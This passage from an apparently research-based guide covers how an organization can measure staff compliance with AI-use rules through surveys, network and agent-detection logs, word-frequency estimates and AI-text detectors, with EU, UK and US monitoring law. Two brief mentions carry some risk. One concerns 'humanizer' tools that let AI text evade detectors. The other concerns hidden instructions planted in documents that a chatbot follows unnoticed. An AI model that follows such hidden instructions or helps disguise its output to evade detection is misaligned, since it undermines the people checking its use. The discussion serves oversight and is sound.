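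The researchers then studied 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. These workers had donated their chat histories to an earlier study and now uploaded their Prolific records too. The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. In 12,564 submissions, the researchers found ChatGPT messages that the worker had sent between starting and finishing the study. A language model then classified whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. On a sample of 100 submissions, its classifications matched a human reader's 88% of the time.

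Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study. But they had used it on only 7,100 submissions, or 1%, and the rate did not detectably rise in more than three years. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the workers, made 64% of those submissions. Without them the rate would have been 0.4%. These rates are far below earlier estimates from tasks that invite AI use, such as summarizing texts in a 2023 crowd-work experiment.

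The 68% of workers whose donated histories showed AI use can't be compared directly with the 11% who admitted it in the survey, because the two groups are too different. Everyone who donated a history used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of those surveyed. The donors were also younger and more often American. Most importantly, they had an average of about 1,750 recorded submissions each. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of using ChatGPT on any given study has an 83% chance of using it at least once in 1,750 studies. That person might not think that asking about one question counts as help, or might well have forgotten it, which anonymity can't correct.

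Still, differences in ChatGPT use don't explain the whole gap. If the weekly users in the survey had behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the full sample would have used AI on a study (0.63 × 0.68), about three times the list estimate. Both ways of asking probably missed some people, though it's unclear how many.

The true rate among the donors could be higher than 1%, because over three-quarters of them also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have. The rate among all Prolific workers could be lower, because many use ChatGPT less than the donors do. The 1% also isn't a rate of violations, since the researchers usually didn't know whether a study allowed AI. They could confirm that the study's instructions prohibited it for 61 of the affected submissions. The studies' organizers had decided whether to pay for 60 of these, and they paid for all 60. The organizers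 may not have known about the AI use, since more than half of all affected submissions included answers such as ratings or multiple choices, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check.

### When each way of asking is worth its cost

The number of people an organization can ask rules out some methods. The margins below use the agency's figures, and a list experiment splits the staff into two equal groups.

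| Staff asked | Direct question | Randomized response | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.5 points | 9.5 points | 23.6 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 6.0 points | 14.9 points |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 3.0 points | 7.5 points |

A small organization should ask staff directly about their AI use and treat the reported rate as a minimum, at least where staff have reason to hide it. A list experiment can't compare one department of 200 people with another, because a margin of error of 23.6 points would exceed almost any difference between them. Direct questions are also good enough for matters staff have little reason to hide, such as whether they have read the policy and which jobs the approved assistant can't do.

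The indirect methods are worth considering if the rule-breaking that staff don't admit to would change a decision. The agency might offer extra training if 12% of staff break the rule but replace its approved assistant if 25% do. It could then survey 2,000 people by randomized response, which is more precise than a list experiment but requires respondents to trust it more. Staff should roll a real die in private, since few would trust one on the employer's website, and an outside body should collect the answers. If a pilot shows that many people don't trust the die or ignore the instructions, a list experiment with a short list is safer.

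The agency can also test a method before relying on it. Suppose its records show that 30% of staff missed a training deadline. It could ask about the deadline in the same survey, using the same die. If the estimate is 15%, staff aren't following the procedure, and the estimate for client records is probably too low as well.

An indirect method is especially useful when the agency is about to change its penalties. Suppose it announces that violations will lead to dismissal, and the share of staff who admit to them when asked directly falls from 12% to 6%. Violations may have halved, or 20% of staff may still be breaking the rule, with the share of them who admit it down from 60% to 30%. Randomized response with 2,000 people before and after could usually distinguish a fall in violations from 20% to 10% from no change, provided that the threat didn't also make staff doubt that the die protects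 them. A list experiment of the same size might miss a fall that large, because its margin of error on the change is about 10.5 points.

None of these surveys measures the share of tasks that break the rule. To estimate it, the agency could ask each person about the last client record they handled and weight the answers by caseload. But at the true rate of 1%, 500 honest staff would report only about five violations, and the indirect methods' margins of error are several times larger than that rate.

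## Read the logs

Unlike surveys, logs don't depend on what staff remember and are willing to admit. They can also cover every task on the systems that keep them, so they are a good way to measure a violation that occurs in only 1% of tasks. But most logs record only that someone contacted an AI service, which doesn't by itself break the agency's client records rule.

### What each kind of record shows

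Many organizations send staff web traffic through a gateway that records which account contacted which site, when, and how much data it sent. Software then compares the sites with a catalogue of known services. Canale and Soulis report that one such product, Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps, lists more than 31,000 applications but can't discover any that aren't on its list. Unless the organization decrypts the traffic, the record doesn't include what people typed.

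Suppose 5,000 of the agency's staff open a public chatbot on an office computer in one month, and 1,400 of them enter something from a client's file. The gateway records look much the same for everyone who visited, so a manager who treated every visitor as a violator would also accuse the 3,600 who entered no client data there. The gateway also doesn't record chatbot use on personal phones connected to a mobile network.

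Data loss prevention tools come closer to measuring compliance with the rule. They inspect text and files leaving a work computer and raise an alert when something matches a pattern, such as the format of a claim number. One of the Australian infrastructure organizations that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied had more than 1,300 alerts in a month. The number of alerts can differ from the number of violations, because an alert may come from a blank form or a made-up training case, and the tool can miss details with no fixed format, such as a description of someone's illness. A leader at another organization said the alerts worked only "to some extent".

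An inventory of the programs on work computers shows which AI products staff have installed, but not whether they use them. Old settings can also mislead. On the laptop that Canale and Soulis used for testing, three removed tools had left folders behind. An earlier version of their software also reported traces of a tool that wasn't installed, because another product from the same vendor now used its folder. A running program doesn't prove use either, since two of the AI services on the laptop ran in the background whether or not anyone used them.

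Browser records can cover a work laptop used at home, which the office gateway may miss. They show the pages someone visited and the add-ons they installed, some of which contain AI. They don't reliably distinguish AI features from the sites that contain them, so a search that returned an AI-written answer may look like any other search. They also reveal much that is unrelated to AI, such as visits to a health clinic's website.

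Expense claims and company card payments show who subscribes to AI tools, and sign-in records can show who used a work email address to open an account. These records miss most use because far more people use free chatbots than pay for one. Someone who claims a subscription as an expense isn't hiding it, and the manager who approved the claim may have thought it was allowed. The records are therefore better for finding confusion about the rules than deliberate violations.

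The approved assistant's logs show who used it and when, and sometimes what they asked, as at the Chinese medical-device company. They can't show use of other tools, but they can help with the agency's letters rule. If a caseworker asks the assistant to draft a letter at ten o'clock and sends that client a letter at noon without declaring AI use, the agency has a reason to look further, though the caseworker may have rejected the draft and written the letter unaided.

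| Record | Evidence on the client records rule | Evidence on the AI-drafted letters rule |
|---|---|---|
| Web gateway | Contact with an unapproved tool | Contact with a tool that could have drafted the letter |
| Data loss alerts | A probable violation, which a reviewer has to confirm | None |
| Installed programs | Access to an unapproved tool | Access to a tool that could have drafted the letter |
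| Browser records | Contact with an unapproved tool, including away from the office | Contact with a tool that could have drafted the letter |
| Expense claims and accounts | Access to an unapproved tool | Access to a tool that could have drafted the letter |
| Approved assistant's logs | None, since client records may go there | A request for a draft, to compare with the declaration |

### Why agents are harder to see than chatbots

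People usually use chatbots through a web page, and the gateway records the site's address. An agent often runs on the laptop and contacts a language model directly. The gateway may record that connection but not which program opened it, so an approved program and an unapproved script that use the same AI company look the same in the logs. Some AI services also share internet addresses with unrelated websites. A model that runs on the laptop needs no outside connection, so the gateway may not record its use.

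An inventory can miss agents that employees write themselves, since a working agent takes only a few dozen lines of code. Canale and Soulis compared the traces left by a commercial agent, Claude Code, with those left by a home-made one. Claude Code left six kinds of evidence, including its program name, installation record and settings. The home-made agent left two: a connection to an AI company and the commands it ran. An inventory would list only Python, the general-purpose software that ran the home-made agent's script.

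An organization could instead look for programs that behave like agents, which keep a connection open and run commands on the computer. But the tools programmers use to install and build software do this too. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but contact different services. If an agent and an ordinary program are behavioural twins, a detector that considers only behaviour has to flag both or neither, so it is wrong about one of them.

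Canale and Soulis call this result trivial, and it applies only to exact twins. Real agents may differ from ordinary programs in ways a better behavioural detector could use, such as the timing of a model's answer as it arrives. Canale and Soulis didn't test such a detector.

### A test of agent detection

Their own program, Agent Detector, checks connections on a Windows computer against a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services, then checks whether the program making the connection also runs commands. It doesn't read prompts or files.

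A test of Agent Detector reported in November 2026 ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads five times each on one workstation. Most of the agents were short scripts that contacted a real AI service and ran a harmless command every few seconds. They used an invalid key, so the service refused each request. The AI components, such as a script that queried a model but couldn't act on the answer, counted separately. Three of the ordinary workloads ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted non-AI services. Five were routine programming jobs, and the last checked for an error that Agent Detector had made before.

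The table counts a program as flagged if the method flagged it in most of the five runs.

| Method | Agents flagged, out of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, in software that runs scripts | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, in any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. Agent Detector flagged none of these and found all three AI components.

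The test shows why behaviour isn't enough, but it is weak evidence of how well Agent Detector would perform across an organization. Canale and Soulis had corrected the program after earlier versions flagged one of the ordinary workloads and missed four of the agents, so those cases no longer test it fairly. The program detected two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. It flagged none of the nine ordinary workloads, but by the reasoning used earlier for audits, that shows with 95% confidence only that the false positive rate is below about 28% (0.72⁹ is about 5%), assuming the workloads are typical. Among 20,000 computers without an agent, a false positive rate of 1% would flag 200 of them.

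The scans also began within seconds of each agent starting, whereas the program is meant to run once an hour. To test the effect of timing, Canale and Soulis ran an agent that contacted its AI service every ten seconds and closed the connection after five seconds, and scanned it 40 times at random intervals. Agent Detector detected it in 15 scans, or 38%. If each hourly scan independently had the same chance, the program would have a 98% chance (1 − 0.625⁸) of detecting an agent at least once during eight hours of work, but only a 38% chance of detecting one that worked for a single hour.

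That agent used an AI company with its own internet addresses. For services that share addresses with other websites, Agent Detector also has to catch the agent running a command, which it did in only 4 of the 40 scans. At that rate, the chance of detecting the agent over eight hours falls to 57%. The chance may be even lower because the program can often link such a connection to the AI service only for the first few minutes.

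A scan can miss an agent, so a clean result is weak evidence that a computer has none. Finding an agent doesn't establish a violation of the client records rule, because the agent may never have opened a client's file.

### Estimate how many people the logs miss

The agency can use two incomplete lists of people to estimate how many are on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch has marks.

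Suppose reviewers confirm that the 1,400 staff flagged by the data loss alerts put client records into an unapproved tool that month. The agency then offers an amnesty to anyone who reports doing the same that month, and 600 people come forward, 210 of whom are among the 1,400.

The logs caught 210 of the 600 people who confessed, or 35%. If they caught the same share of everyone who broke the rule, the 1,400 are 35% of the total:

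number of violators = 1,400 × 600 / 210 = 4,000

The two lists together include 1,790 people, so about 2,210 are on neither. With lists of this size, the estimate would vary by about 400 in either direction by chance alone.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that violators who appear in the logs are as likely to confess as other violators. That is often false. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 violators break the rule often, and that 80% of them appear in the logs and 30% confess. Of the other 3,000, 20% appear in the logs and 10% confess. The logs still contain 1,400 violators (800 + 600), and 600 still confess (300 + 300), but now 300 people appear on both lists (240 + 60). The estimate falls to 1,400 × 600 / 300 = 2,800, which is 1,200 too low.

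Anything else that makes the same people likely to appear on both lists also lowers the estimate. If the agency told staff that the logs had flagged them before it opened the amnesty, many would confess because they had nothing left to hide. People who use only their own phones and would never confess cannot appear on either list, so the estimate leaves them out.

The estimate can also be too high. Staff who openly use a chatbot on an office computer may not know that they are breaking a rule, so they don't confess, while those who use their phones may feel guilty enough to come forward. If this left only 140 people on both lists, the estimate would be 6,000. Mistaken flags also raise the estimate. If 140 of the 1,400 flagged staff had uploaded only made-up training cases, and none of them confessed, the correct calculation would be 1,260 × 600 / 210 = 3,600.

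The agency's estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high, because frequent violations leave more traces and are harder to forget. The agency should treat 4,000 as closer to a minimum than a midpoint, and compare it with an anonymous survey, which has different weaknesses. The randomized response survey also gave an estimate of 20% of staff.

Unlike that survey, the two-list method needs names. Staff would find the amnesty hard to believe if managers held the list of people who had confessed, so an outside body could match the lists and give the agency only the three totals.

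### Limits on monitoring in the EU

An employer that collects these records is monitoring its staff, even if it is interested only in their AI use. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any record that can be linked to a person. In a 2017 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national data protection authorities, said such monitoring must be strictly necessary for a legitimate purpose and proportionate to it. Employers must also give staff effective notice.

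Canale and Soulis explain that a company using their detector would normally have as its legal basis a legitimate interest in keeping its systems secure. A public authority can't use that basis for its official tasks and needs another. Staff consent rarely works, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. If monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to staff, the employer must also assess its effect on them before it begins. Even hourly scans that record only the names of AI tools add up to a timeline of someone's working day, so an employer has to decide how long to keep the results and who can see them.

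Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy (2025), applied these principles to the Lombardy Region, a public body much like the invented agency. The region let staff visit any site not on a blocked list and kept all the browsing logs. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Metadata, the Italian Data Protection Authority intervenes on the Extension* (2025), a law firm's summary of the decision, the region kept the logs for 365 days and could link them to individual employees through its suppliers. It hadn't assessed the risks, and it had neither a union agreement nor the labour inspectorate's approval, one of which Italian law requires for tools that make remote monitoring of staff possible.

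The authority fined the region €50,000 and ordered it to keep identifiable logs for no more than 90 days. The region also had to anonymize its records of attempts to reach blocked sites. Under an order like that, an employer could count how often staff tried to open a banned chatbot, but couldn't discipline anyone for trying or match the attempts to a list of people who had admitted using one.

Works councils, which represent employees inside a company, may also have a say in monitoring. Canale and Soulis note that French employers with at least 50 staff must inform and consult theirs before introducing a way to monitor employees' activity. German works councils have a stronger right, called co-determination. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* describes a January 2024 case in which the Hamburg Labour Court held that this right didn't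 cover a policy allowing staff to use ChatGPT through private accounts. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that one of the court's reasons was that private accounts aren't a technical device for monitoring staff. An employer that installed a detector on work computers, or kept logs of each person's use of a company assistant, could hardly make the same argument.

### Limits in the UK and the US

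The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, expects employers to define a purpose for monitoring, choose the least intrusive way to achieve it, and tell staff what they monitor and why. Its guidance, *Data protection and monitoring workers*, gives the example of an employer that finds a few remote workers started later than they had recorded, and lets managers check everyone through their webcams. The ICO considers this disproportionate because the employer could have compared the workers' log-on times with the start times they had recorded and asked them to explain any differences.

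The same guidance allows secret monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct. It also warns employers that a ban they don't enforce can't justify monitoring. Its example is a firm that prohibits personal phone calls but overlooks a few. A manager who has ignored chatbot use for a year probably couldn't use a ban to justify monitoring either.

In *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*, the ICO tells employers who monitor emails and messages to start with traffic data and use it to narrow any later review of the content. The agency could likewise check gateway records first and read what staff entered only where those records give it a reason to. The ICO also suggests aggregated reports that don't identify individuals, which would be enough to show which departments use public chatbots most. When staff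 work on their own devices, employers shouldn't capture their private use. The ICO is reviewing this page because of changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

US employers have more freedom, as no general federal law requires them to tell staff about monitoring. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages but makes exceptions for consent and for some business purposes, so many employers have staff sign a policy that permits monitoring. Some states have stricter rules. Since May 2022, for example, New York has required private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

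Government employers in the US are also bound by the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a police department's review of an officer's messages on a city pager because the review had a legitimate work purpose and wasn't excessively intrusive. A court would probably consider the same two points if a US agency reviewed staff conversations with a chatbot.

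### What monitoring does to trust

Staff may accept a rule and still resent the way their employer checks it. In a survey for the ICO, 70% of the public said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO publishes new guidance on monitoring employees*. Only 19% believed that an employer had monitored them (ICO, 2023). Since almost every large office keeps some kind of network log, many of the others have probably been monitored without knowing it, and may feel deceived when they find out.

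Research gives employers little reason to expect electronic monitoring to improve behaviour by itself. A 2022 analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and some evidence that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was open and less invasive. In an experiment published the same year by Chase Thiel and colleagues, employees who were told that software was monitoring them cheated more on a task than those who weren't. The researchers suggested that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. Neither study concerned AI rules, and a log that records only website addresses is less invasive than software that tracks someone's every action.

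The purpose of monitoring probably matters as much as the amount. Several of the Australian organizations monitored AI use to talk to staff about it, and one used the results to decide which tools to approve. A caseworker could reasonably accept a log that leads to a better assistant, but not the use of the same log in a performance review. If an employer promises to use logs to improve its tools and later uses them to judge performance, staff would doubt its next amnesty or anonymous survey. The employer may also break the law, because UK employers generally can't reuse monitoring data for an incompatible purpose.

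The agency should therefore publish what each log contains, who can read it and when it deletes the entries. It should also let people see and challenge their own records before it acts on them. The ICO advises this because monitoring software can make mistakes. For example, a caseworker flagged for uploading a client's file may be able to show that the file was from a training case.

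## Examine the finished work

The agency can't be sure from its logs which of the letters it sent were AI-drafted. The letters themselves may provide the evidence, because chatbots use some words and phrases more often than people do.

Estimating what share of the agency's letters AI drafted is much easier than deciding whether AI drafted a particular letter. A slight change in wording can be unmistakable across 100,000 letters even if nobody could be sure that AI drafted any one of them.

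### Estimate the share from word frequencies

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much of a collection of peer reviews AI had written or heavily altered, without classifying individual reviews. They took reviews from before ChatGPT, which people must have written, and had a language model write reviews under the same instructions. They counted how many sentences contained each word in the human reviews and in the AI ones. They then found the mixture of the two that best matched a new set of reviews.

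The agency could do this with its letters. Suppose "additionally" appears in 2% of sentences in letters from before ChatGPT and in 12% of sentences in letters that a chatbot writes for the agency as a test. In this month's letters it appears in 2.6% of sentences. If a share *a* of the sentences came from AI, then:

2.6% = (1 − *a*) × 2% + *a* × 12%

so *a* is 0.6/10, or 6%.

An estimate based on a single word is unreliable, so the real method uses hundreds or thousands. For each sentence, it calculates the probability of its combination of words if a person wrote it (P) and if AI did (Q). If AI wrote a fraction *a* of the sentences, the overall probability of that combination is (1 − *a*) × P + *a* × Q. The method multiplies these overall probabilities across all the sentences and chooses the value of *a* that maximizes the product.

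Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied the method to 1.1 million papers. They estimated that AI had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024, compared with 7.7% in mathematics. When they tested the method on mixtures with known AI shares from 0% to 25%, the estimates were within 3.5 percentage points. Having a model proofread the abstracts raised the estimate by only about one point, so the method mostly measures heavier rewriting. That suits the agency, whose disclosure rule doesn't cover spelling corrections.

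The method overestimates AI text when there is little of it. For November 2022, before almost anyone could have used ChatGPT, it estimated 2.4% for computer science and 3.4% for the Nature group's journals. The agency should therefore also test it on letters from 2022 that it didn't use for its word counts. If the estimate for those letters is 3%, about half of the agency's 6% is probably error.

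Even a rough estimate can show where or when AI use is higher. In the study of peer reviews, the estimated AI share rose sharply in the last three days before the deadline. A similar rise in the agency's letters at the end of each month would suggest that workload affects AI use, and the agency could detect this pattern without accusing any caseworker.

### Look for words that suddenly became common

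In a 2025 study of biomedical abstracts, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated AI use without needing AI-written text for comparison. They projected each word's frequency from its trend before ChatGPT, then looked for words that became far more common than projected. If a word appears in 3% of abstracts when the trend implies 1%, and AI explains the whole rise, AI affected at least 2% of abstracts. The true share is higher because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain that word.

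The assumption that AI explains the rise needs checking. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) studied 1.8 million engineering articles and found that 31 words associated with AI appeared 82% more often in abstracts than their earlier trend implied. "Underscore" appeared 24 times as often. Four equally formal words that aren't on the published lists of AI-associated words, such as "moreover", appeared 16% less often than projected, so academic prose hadn't simply become more formal. Cokyasar also repeated the analysis with false release dates in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and found departures of only 4% to 7% from the projected trend. These checks make other explanations less likely, but they don't prove that AI caused the change.

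The agency would have to make similar checks, because a new letter template or a change in benefit law could also make a word suddenly common. It would have to keep its word list up to date too. In Cokyasar's data, use of the AI-associated words peaked in June 2025 and had fallen by 12% by December. From the first half of that year to the second, "showcase" fell by 34%, while "paradigm" rose by 78%. Someone who tracked only "showcase" might conclude that engineers were giving up AI, when the models or the way people used them had probably changed.

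### How good are AI detectors?

Counting words such as "additionally" can't show whether AI drafted a particular letter, since people use them too. An AI-text detector gives each document a score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human documents but misses more AI ones. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy, but the best commercial products have become much more accurate.

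In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one, RoBERTa. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, résumés and restaurant reviews, and had four language models write a matching passage for each. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.5, with ranges across the four language models.

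| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa misses little only because it flags nearly everything, so a detector's sensitivity means little without its false positive rate.

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the commercial detectors on text from newer models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught nearly every AI passage written from a simple prompt. When the models imitated an author's style from five writing samples, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages, and 24% to 29% of scientific ones. A caseworker who gives a chatbot a few old letters to imitate, perhaps only to keep the tone consistent, could escape detection the same way.

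Both tests used passages that were entirely human or entirely AI, but many letters are a mixture. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) had a language model make extremely minor edits to human texts. GPTZero flagged 65% of them, Pangram 43% and ZeroGPT, another detector, 32%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts after AI editing, and GPTZero 38% to 49%. When a "humanizer", a tool that disguises AI text, reworked texts that AI had rewritten, the detectors caught fewer than 4%. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different humanizer, so a detector that withstands one humanizer may fail against another.

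Whether a flag on an edited letter is a mistake depends on the agency's rule. The agency requires a declaration if AI rewrote a sentence and the caseworker kept it, so a flag is correct in that case. If AI only fixed the spelling, the flag is wrong. Academics draw a similar line. *Perceptions and Detection of AI Use in Manuscript Preparation for Academic Journals* (Chemaya and Martin, 2023) reports a survey in which 22% thought authors should report using ChatGPT to fix grammar, and 52% thought they should report using it to rewrite text. The detector tested in the paper often gave high scores to both kinds of edits.

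Error rates also differ by language and by writer. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-generated. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic writing that non-native English speakers produced before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector. An agency whose caseworkers include many second-language writers can't rely on a vendor's average error rate.

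The agency can run its own test of the detector's false positive rate, as *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did with application essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly flagged few of these essays when the researchers counted only its "AI" verdicts. When they also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones, the false positive rate rose about tenfold. The agency therefore has to choose its settings before it measures the rate and keep the same settings afterward.

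### Correct the count for the detector's mistakes

Suppose the agency runs a detector on 2,000 letters written before ChatGPT was released, and it flags 20, a false positive rate of 1%. Caseworkers then write 500 test letters wholly or partly with AI, and the detector flags 400, a sensitivity of 80%. The detector then flags 90 of 1,000 recent letters picked at random.

The 90 flags include some human letters and leave out some AI ones. If the true prevalence is *p*, the share of letters flagged should be:

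0.09 = 0.80 × *p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

prevalence = (0.09 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 10.1%

The margin of error from sampling 1,000 letters is about 2.2 points, so the range is roughly 8% to 12%.

If 2% of the letters carry a declaration, and all the declarations are true, staff declared about 20% of the AI-drafted letters (2/10.1). That is the compliance rate for the disclosure rule, which the agency could not calculate without an estimate of how many letters were AI-drafted.

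This result depends on the two error rates. The old letters contain no AI spelling corrections, so the false positive rate for today's letters may be higher than 1%. If it is 3%, the prevalence falls to 7.8% (0.06/0.77) and about three in four AI-drafted letters are undeclared. If caseworkers used AI more heavily in the test than they do at work, the true sensitivity is lower. If it is 60%, the prevalence is 13.6% and 85% of AI-drafted letters are undeclared. Most AI-drafted letters lack a declaration in either case.

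### When a flag is probably right

A detector accurate enough to estimate how common AI use is may still be a poor basis for accusing someone. The table applies the same error rates to 1,000 letters at two levels of AI use.

| | 10.1% of letters AI-drafted | 1% of letters AI-drafted |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted letters | 101 | 10 |
| AI-drafted letters flagged | 81 | 8 |
| Other letters | 899 | 990 |
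| Other letters flagged | 9 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | about 45% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When AI drafting is rare, false flags on the many letters written without AI outnumber the few correct flags. A flag that is right 90% of the time across the agency could therefore be wrong more than half the time in a department where hardly anyone uses AI. To make 99% of flags correct at a prevalence of 1%, with the same sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 12,000. The agency would need tens of thousands of old letters to confirm a rate that low, so Epoch AI's clean result on 495 passages isn't enough.

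Checking every letter also gives each caseworker many chances to be wrongly flagged. With a 1% false-positive rate, someone who writes 100 letters a month without AI has a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), if the mistakes are independent. They may not be. A person whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could get several false flags a month while most colleagues get none, so repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem. Before treating a flag as a possible violation, the agency should compare the letter with its drafts and the same person's old letters, or with the assistant's logs. Hidden instructions in documents, which a chatbot follows but a reader doesn't notice, can provide evidence that doesn't depend on style.

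### A study of 5,114 journals

Scientific journals provide the largest test of disclosure rules so far. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu found no policy for the other 1,529 journals.

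He and Bu applied the mixture method to the adjectives in the papers' abstracts to estimate how fast the AI share grew each month. It grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy, and the small difference was well within chance (p = 0.72). The pattern held across broad fields and in both open-access and subscription journals. They checked the estimates with a list of AI-associated words, the excess-word method and a commercial detector. The word list and the excess-word method agreed closely with the mixture method, and the detector agreed less closely.

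He and Bu then searched the full text of 164,579 papers for disclosures of AI use in writing. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) had one. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025, but the estimated AI share was then about 40 times as high. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported this as one disclosure for every 40 suspected papers.

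### What the journal study can't settle

He and Bu conclude that current policies have largely failed to restrain AI use or promote transparency. The evidence on restraint is weak because they didn't know when each policy began. A journal that adopted one in December 2024 counts as having a policy throughout, including two years when its authors had no rule. By October 2025 nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of them classified in the study as having no policy. Such misclassification tends to hide any difference between the groups. Publication also takes months, so recent rules may not yet have affected the papers. A better comparison would follow each journal before and after its policy began.

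Nearly all the policies also permitted AI. Among the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% allowed authors to use it for writing and editing, so one would expect equal growth if authors used AI as the rules allowed. The study provides almost no evidence about bans, because only 27 journals had one and He and Bu grouped them with the journals that required disclosure.

The evidence on transparency is stronger, though the 40 to 1 ratio is uncertain. He and Bu's sample includes only 4,513 full-text papers from 2025, so the 0.43% for the first quarter represents at most about 20 papers. The ratio also compares an estimate for abstracts as a group with a count of individual papers that disclose AI use. The method can't identify individual suspected papers, so He and Bu couldn't check whether those papers disclosed it.

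It also can't distinguish permitted polishing from AI writing the substance. Some journals exempt light editing from disclosure, so an unknown share of the undeclared use broke no rule. Glynn, a critic Bradford interviewed for *The Scientist*, argues that publishers should remove these exemptions because nobody knows where light editing ends.

The agency's estimate avoids some of these problems because it compares declarations with the detector's results on the same 1,000 letters, all written under one rule for how much AI text counts.

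### Later counts of disclosure

Newer studies have found disclosure rates much higher than 0.1%. Cokyasar checked a random sample of engineering articles and found AI-writing statements in 1.1% of those from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025. The sample included subscription articles, which He and Bu's downloads tended to miss. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found such statements in 51 of 2,046 articles. *Lexical Diffusion* found them in 28 of 633 articles that one ophthalmology journal published between January 2024 and May 2026.

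In computer science, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found far more. They used a language model to extract statements from papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

| Source | Papers | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers in many fields, 2023 to 2025 | 0.1% |
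| *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* | 2,046 medical education articles | 2.5% |
| Cokyasar | Engineering articles from 2025 | 3.7% |
| *Lexical Diffusion* | 633 ophthalmology articles | 4.4% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% |

Computer scientists probably use AI more than ophthalmologists and are less embarrassed to admit it, but how authors are asked seems to matter too. ICLR encouraged a separate section on AI use, and EMNLP let authors disclose in a submission checklist. Among the engineering articles from 2025 that Cokyasar sampled, 7.0% of those from Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration in the manuscript, had a statement, compared with 2.2% from MDPI and none from the American Chemical Society. Without Elsevier, the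 overall rate would be 1.3%. Cokyasar concludes that the overall rate largely reflects where publishers ask authors to declare. The agency might therefore get more declarations by adding a required field to the program that sends letters than by repeating the rule in an email.

More declarations wouldn't necessarily be more informative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical statement in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors didn't explain the repetition. The statement said that AI had only polished the text, but a detector classified the statement itself as AI-written. Of all the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, a use that the 109 researchers in their survey thought rarely needed disclosing. Only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, the use that those researchers most wanted authors to disclose. Authors may generate data with AI less often than they edit with it,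 but they may also disclose only the uses they expect nobody to object to.

If the agency adds a required field, it should examine a new sample of letters a few months later. Suppose declarations rise from 2% to 8% of letters while the detector's estimate of AI-drafted letters stays at 10%. Staff may be declaring most of their AI drafts, or some may be ticking the box on every letter, including those they wrote themselves. In the first case, the detector would flag about 80% of the declared letters, as it did in the test. If it flags only 30%, many of the declarations are probably false.

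## Restrict access in advance

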